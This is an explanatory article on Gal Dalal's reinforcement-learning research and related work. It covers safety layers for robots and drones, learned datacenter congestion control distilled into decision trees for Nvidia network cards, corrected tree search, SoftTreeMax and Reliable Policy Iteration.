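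The linear model's error depends on the machine. In *GUARD*, a benchmark for safe RL, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) found the model highly effective for a drone and a three-joint arm. It was less accurate for a four-legged robot with eight motorized joints, and violations rose considerably.

Learning the model from data also takes many training examples. In *safe-control-gym* (2021), Yuan, Hall and colleagues compared an RL agent with a safety layer against controllers that start from an approximate physical model. All of them ended up respecting the limits about equally well, but the agent with the layer needed far more training examples. When a simulated quadrotor had to follow a path that went outside its limits, the layer reduced violations, but the agent struggled to balance following the path against staying fully within bounds.

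### What has replaced it

Later methods keep the idea of a minimal correction but change what the layer predicts. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained several networks to estimate whether a four-legged robot will still be on its feet a set number of steps from now. Treating this estimate as a single constraint lets them use a closed-form correction much like the 2018 one. In simulation, their robot fell less often when they pushed it or put it on uneven ground. Looking further ahead helped with delayed failures, but made the networks harder to train and could make the robot too cautious.

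*CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of several limits with a safety layer for a simulated quadrotor. The layer has five constraints: four limit the drone's tilt and one makes its rotation settle down. The drone has three torques to adjust, so at most three independent constraints can be active at once, which leaves 26 combinations. The layer checks them all and picks the smallest valid correction, the same search that Dalal and colleagues had suggested for small numbers of constraints. The drone never exceeded its tilt limit of 60° on the training path, but it tilted as far as 99.9° when it started far from its path. This is probably partly because the tilt constraints still cover only the next step.

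A formal guarantee requires more knowledge of the system. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train a backup policy that brings a quadrotor back to a stable hover. Before every action, their layer simulates the next two seconds under this policy and allows only actions that keep a safe return possible. With three limits at once, each decision involves 312 inequalities, which a solver handles in under a millisecond. All 10,000 test episodes were safe. But the proof holds only if the equations of motion are known and correct, whereas Dalal's method was meant for systems where engineers have only logs.

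### Does the policy itself become safe?

A safety layer can turn a slightly unsafe action and a very unsafe one into the same action. In the server room example, the layer turned (1, 0.5) into (0.4, 0.2). It does the same to (2, 1), because the prediction is then 31 and λ is 0.8. Both proposals lead to the same result, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the milder one.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. They found that it does more harm when the correction is part of the policy, as in Dalal's design, than when the agent treats it as part of the environment. A layer inside the policy removes part of the signal the policy learns from. Penalizing large corrections largely fixes this, and Dalal's design can then match or beat the one that treats the correction as part of the environment.

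An agent may learn to avoid the limits, or it may keep proposing unsafe actions and depend on the layer to correct them. Dalal and colleagues had some evidence that their agent learned to avoid the limits. In a video of Spaceship-Corridor, the ship turns red when the layer intervenes, and this happens less and less often as training goes on. They did not report a test with the layer switched off after training.

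Yun and colleagues did run that test. Their quadrotor stayed below a 3-meter ceiling in all 1,000 episodes with the layer on, and the same policy crossed the ceiling in every episode with the layer off. But they had rewarded the policy for following a loop that rises to 3.5 meters, with no penalty for crossing the ceiling. Without the layer, it peaked an average of 0.49 meters above the ceiling, so it was roughly following the loop it had been trained to fly.

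Cesareo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that their policies "internalize safe behavior". Drones trained with the layer strayed an average of 0.062 to 0.067 meters from the training path when it was off, compared with 0.157 meters for a drone trained without a layer. They strayed almost the same distance with the layer on, which suggests that it no longer had much to correct. But these distances measure how closely the drones followed the path, and the paper gives no count of tilt violations with the layer off.

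The two results are compatible because they measure different things on different tasks. Training does little to teach a policy to respect a limit when the reward lies beyond it and the layer always corrects unsafe actions. It does more when staying within the limit also helps with the task, as it did in Dalal's corridor.

Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, compared the same policies with and without a safety layer. They trained simulated drones to fly through narrow mazes by imitating an expert controller, which is not RL. They used training sets of three sizes and made 108 test flights for each. With the smallest set, drones trained with the layer reached the goal 102 times and never hit a wall. When the layer was bypassed, they reached the goal 78 times and hit a wall 6 times, always at the same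 bend. With the two larger sets, they hit no walls either way, but bypassing the layer cut arrivals from 90 to 54 and from 96 to 72. The policies had mostly learned to avoid walls but still needed the layer to reach the goal reliably. Even with the full training set, the layer changed about two-fifths of the proposed actions.

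## What has he worked on at Nvidia?

At Nvidia, Dalal has worked on network hardware and learning theory. After Nvidia bought the network equipment maker Mellanox in April 2020, he began working on the hardware project with Mellanox's engineers in Israel, according to Merritt's article *The Data Center's Traffic Cop* on Nvidia's blog.

### Congestion in a datacenter

Servers in a datacenter send each other data through switches, and each continuous stream from one server to another is called a *flow*. When several flows reach a switch faster than it can pass the data on, the excess waits in a buffer. Packets of data take longer to arrive as the buffer fills, and once it is full the switch drops new ones. Congestion control slows the senders to prevent this, but slowing them too much wastes capacity.

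Engineers usually write the rules for congestion control by hand. The widely used DCQCN slows a flow when switches signal congestion, while Swift reacts to delays. In *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021), Tessler, Shpigelman, Dalal and colleagues replaced such rules with a policy learned by RL.

A separate copy of the policy controls each flow. Its only inputs are the flow's sending rate and *round-trip time* (RTT), the time a packet takes to reach its destination and return. It has no information about other flows. After each new RTT measurement, it multiplies the sending rate by a number between 0.8 and 1.2. The reward is:

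reward = −(target − (RTT / base RTT) × √rate)²

The base RTT is the round-trip time in an empty network, and the target is a constant that all flows share. This formula leads flows to divide a link equally without communicating. Suppose two flows use 81% and 19% of a link, round trips take twice as long as in an empty network, and the target is 1.41. The faster flow's product is 2 × √0.81 = 1.8, so it gets more reward by slowing down. The slower flow's product is 2 × √0.19 = 0.87, so it gets more by speeding up. Both reach the target when each has half the link, because 2 × √0.5 = 1.41.

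Standard RL algorithms failed at this task. Many need a value function, which is hard to estimate when each agent observes so little of the network. Policies that choose actions partly at random also kept the flows from stabilizing. Tessler and colleagues used the reward formula to work out whether a higher or lower rate would bring a flow closer to the target, and adjusted the policy accordingly.

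They trained it on at most eight flows and tested it on up to 8,192, all going to one receiver. In the largest simulation, it used 92% of the switch's capacity, close to DCQCN's 95%. But packets waited 42 microseconds in the queue, compared with 12 for DCQCN, and the slowest flow had 29% of the fastest one's rate, compared with 64% for DCQCN. Swift lost packets for long periods in the same test. DCQCN failed a different test, in which short bursts interrupt a long flow that should then return to full speed. The learned policy coped with every type of traffic, though it often wasn't the best for a given type.

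Merritt says it has at least 1.5 times the throughput and a quarter of the latency of the best rule-based method. The paper's results show no advantage that large when many servers send to one or when all servers send to all.

### Fitting the policy onto a network card

The simulations assumed that a network card could compute each action in about a microsecond. On the first real cards, the neural network took about 400 microseconds. Round trips in these datacenters take around 10 microseconds, so the buffer could overflow before the policy reacted.

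In *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* (2022), Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues, with Dalal as last author, set a limit of about 2 microseconds for running the neural network. The processors on Nvidia's ConnectX-6Dx card can't do floating-point arithmetic and have only hundreds of bytes of memory for the program, while the original network had 2,753 weights. A smaller network with integer arithmetic still took 450 microseconds. Replacing its built-in memory with a short list of recent inputs cut this to 17 microseconds.

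The remaining step was *distillation*, training a simpler model to imitate a complex one. The researchers recorded the trained network's inputs and actions, then fitted *boosted decision trees* to reproduce the actions. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a number. In boosting, each new tree corrects the error left by the earlier ones, and the action is the sum of their outputs. The final policy had up to ten trees, each at most four tests deep. It took 0.9 microseconds per decision, 500 times faster than the 450-microsecond network and about 19 times faster than the 17-microsecond one.

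In a test with seven cards on one switch and 16 flows, the faster of the two networks delivered 91% of the link's capacity in useful data, slightly more than the trees' 86%. With 64 flows, it delivered 31% and lost about 60,000 packets per flow, while the trees stayed at 86% and lost fewer than two per flow. The network and the trees performed almost identically in simulations that gave them the same reaction time, so the network did worse with 64 flows because it reacted too slowly, not because it made poor decisions.

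Fuhrer and colleagues then ran the trees on a cluster of 64 servers. When many servers sent to one, DCQCN delivered slightly more useful data than the trees but with much longer delays. When every server sent to every other, the trees did better on both measures. The trees lost at most 2.8 packets per flow in any test, compared with 10.1 for Swift and 886.4 for DCQCN. The Swift comparison is less certain because the researchers had to write their own version, as no official one was available.

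They also fed the policy artificial inputs to find out what it had learned. If a link had been underused and had just reached its target, the policy cut the rate by 8% instead of holding it steady. The researchers think the cut accounts for other flows that may still be speeding up.

It is unclear whether any of this became a product. In 2021, Tessler and colleagues wrote that their algorithm was "being productized" for some of the world's largest datacenters. In an article apparently from 2022, Merritt called the microsecond version "still a work in progress". Fuhrer and colleagues ran it on production cards but described it as an initial step. Nvidia has since applied for a patent on the distillation method and released the training code and simulator as NVlabs' *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control*. There is no known announcement of a product that uses the learned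 policy, or of a customer running it.

### Why looking ahead can make a trained agent worse

Dalal's doctoral work on lookahead dealt with agents that are still learning. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) added tree search to agents that had already finished training. They let Rainbow, a strong agent trained on Atari video games, search ahead in an exact copy of the game. Its scores often fell, sometimes to the level of random play, even though the search gave it more information.

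An example from Breakout shows why. The player moves a paddle to hit a ball, and in one frame the paddle had to go left. The agent's own estimates favored left. A one-step search compares the estimated values of the states that follow each move. The agent had nearly always gone left in such positions during training, so it had little experience of the states that follow other moves and overestimated their values. The search therefore went right. In another game, Frostbite, the agent and the one-step search agreed on only about 2% of moves.

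Searching more branches adds to the problem, since the highest of many noisy estimates is often one with a large upward error. Hallak and colleagues subtract a penalty from every branch that starts with an action other than the agent's own choice:

penalty ≈ γ^d × [√(2 ln A) × (σₑ√d − σₒ√(d−1)) − (σₑ − σₒ)/2]

Here A is the number of actions, d is the search depth, σₒ is the typical error on the agent's preferred branch, and σₑ is the larger error on the others. With four actions, a depth of 2, errors of 1 and 2, and γ at 0.99, the penalty is about 2.5, so the agent switches to another branch only if it looks at least that much better. The derivation assumes normally distributed errors and, as a worst case, that the rewards found during the search do not help identify the best action.

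With the correction, scores rose as the search went deeper, and they often more than doubled without retraining. The researchers also wrote a search that advances all states at the same depth at once on a graphics chip, which cut the running time about 100-fold. This made it practical to use tree search during training as well.

### SoftTreeMax: building the tree into the policy

*Policy gradient* methods adjust a policy's weights in the direction that seems to increase the reward. They estimate this direction, the gradient, from samples of play, and the estimates can vary so much that learning is slow and unstable. A common type of policy, called softmax, gives each action a learned score and makes higher-scoring actions exponentially more likely. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2023), in *SoftTreeMax*, compute the score with a tree search:

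score(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(d−1)r_(d−1) + γ^d θ(s_d)]

The average covers d-step paths that begin with action a, and θ(s_d) is a learned score for the final state. The simulator supplies the rewards along each path, so the neural network only needs to score the final states.

The gradient depends on how the learned scores differ between actions. After several steps, paths that began with different actions tend to reach a similar mix of states. The learned part of the score is then nearly the same for every action, so it has less effect on the choice and the gradient varies less. Dalal and colleagues proved that:

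variance ≤ C × γ^(2d) × |λ₂|^(2(d−1))

C does not depend on the depth d. λ₂ is an eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. Its size, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the influence of the starting state fades, and depends on the rule for choosing actions inside the tree. Each extra level multiplies the bound by γ²λ₂². If γ is 0.99 and λ₂ is 0.5, this factor is 0.245, so five extra levels reduce the bound more than 1,000-fold. If λ₂ is close to 1, each level reduces it by only about 2%.

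Low variance does not guarantee good learning, however, because the proof limits the size of the whole gradient, including the useful part. If λ₂ is 0 and the tree is at least two levels deep, the gradient is zero, so it has no variance, but the policy learns nothing from the leaves. The claim that SoftTreeMax learns better therefore depends on the experiments.

Dalal and colleagues tested SoftTreeMax on Atari games against PPO, a popular policy gradient algorithm. They compared a single SoftTreeMax agent with PPO running 256 copies of the game in parallel. Each run used the same machine and stopped after a week or 200 million steps, whichever came first. PPO reached the step limit within the week. SoftTreeMax earned more reward in every game tested, up to five times as much, and its gradient variance was about 1,000 times lower. In almost all the games, the tree depths with lower variance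 also had higher rewards.

Expanding the tree takes a lot of computation. With four possible actions, a full tree of depth 8 has 65,536 leaves. The researchers kept at most 1,024 states per level from depth 3 onward, so the computation grows in proportion to depth instead of exponentially. Deeper trees still meant fewer training steps in a week, and the best depth differed from game to game. The method also needs a simulator fast enough to run at every step. The 2025 conference version, *Policy Gradient with Tree Expansion*, also covers approximate simulators and proves that the bias they introduce shrinks as they become more accurate.

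### Reliable Policy Iteration

Errors from function approximation can make policy iteration alternate between poor policies. Making the estimates more accurate on average doesn't necessarily help, because a small error in the wrong place can change which action looks best.

Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, a paper that Dalal co-wrote and AISTATS accepted for its 2026 conference, look for safe underestimates instead. Their method, *Reliable Policy Iteration* (RPI), picks the new estimate f that is farthest from the old estimate f_k while satisfying:

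Tf ≥ f ≥ f_k

Tf is the estimate after looking one step ahead: the next reward plus the discounted estimate for what follows under the current policy. Suppose an action pays 1 at every step forever and γ is 0.9, so its true value is 10. An estimate of 8 meets the first condition because 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, which is more than 8, but an estimate of 12 fails it because 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8. Repeating the calculation from 8 gives 8.2, then 8.38, and so on, approaching 10. Any estimate that meets the first condition can only rise toward the true value, so it is a lower bound. The second condition prevents the bound from falling in later rounds.

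The policy can still get worse, but its value never falls below the bound. RPI may also stop early if the function approximator can't represent a better estimate that meets both conditions. The final policy's shortfall is then at most the largest remaining gap between Tf and f, divided by 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, a gap of 1 allows a shortfall of up to 100. The proof requires a full model of the environment and a starting estimate that satisfies the first condition.

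In an inventory problem with 50 stock levels, RPI found better policies on average than two older methods, even though those methods estimated values very accurately. This supports the argument that accurate estimates are not enough to find good policies.

The practical version replaces the strict conditions with penalties. Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Policy Iteration*, train a neural network to minimize the average of:

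−c f + λ₁ max(0, f − y) + λ₂ max(0, q_min − f)

The first term pushes estimates up. The second penalizes any estimate above y, which is Tf calculated from a single observed step. The third penalizes estimates below q_min, a fixed minimum that replaces the previous round's estimate. The network can break either condition if the penalty is small enough, and an estimate can fall as long as it stays above q_min. The guarantees therefore no longer apply, although in the tests the estimates mostly stayed below the true returns.

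One test was CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. The highest possible score was about 99.3. The table gives averages over 10 random seeds for the smallest network, which had two layers of eight neurons.

| Algorithm | Final score | Steps until first solved |
|---|---|---|
| RPI | 85.4 | 66,100 |
| DQN | 42.4 | 55,500 |
| Double DQN | 21.6 | 52,600 |
| PPO | 89.8 | 41,300 |

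DQN and Double DQN, which also choose the action with the highest estimated value, often found a good policy and then lost it. RPI took longer to solve the task but mostly kept its policy. PPO was faster than RPI and scored slightly higher. With 64 neurons per layer, RPI and PPO both scored about 99, while DQN and Double DQN stayed below 70.

The second task, Inverted Pendulum, also involves balancing a pole on a cart. RPI usually learned fastest there, but TD3, an older algorithm, had more consistent final scores. Both tasks are small, so these results are weak evidence of how RPI would do on a harder problem. Eshwar and colleagues also tested RPI on five simulated robots, with five seeds each. It matched or beat DDPG, the 2015 algorithm they had built it on, but they did not compare it with newer methods on the robots.

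### Human feedback and other projects

Dalal has also co-written two mostly theoretical papers about learning when rewards are hard to obtain. The first is about *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare examples of a program's behavior and the program infers a reward from their choices. RLHF often works with surprisingly few comparisons. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) examines why, and describes an algorithm that explores while collecting comparisons. The main result is a guarantee on the algorithm's performance when it asks people relatively few questions.

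*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies how often an agent needs feedback. It divides each episode into equal segments and gives feedback only at the end of each segment. Using more segments exponentially reduces the reward lost during learning if the feedback is a yes or no, but helps surprisingly little if the feedback is the segment's total reward.

*Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) shows how an agent can plan when its actions take effect several steps late, without treating every sequence of pending actions as a separate state. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) studies agents that an outside observer may interrupt, as when an uncomfortable passenger takes over from a self-driving car. In *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal train boosted trees directly by RL, whereas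 the network-card project had to train a neural network first.

Dalal's patent filings cover some of the same work and chip management. Justia's *Patents by Inventor Gal Dalal* lists one granted patent, from January 2024, for an agent that sets the clock speeds of a computer's components within a shared operating budget. It also lists applications for congestion control, corrected tree search, search depths that vary by state, and a learned policy for managing cache memory.
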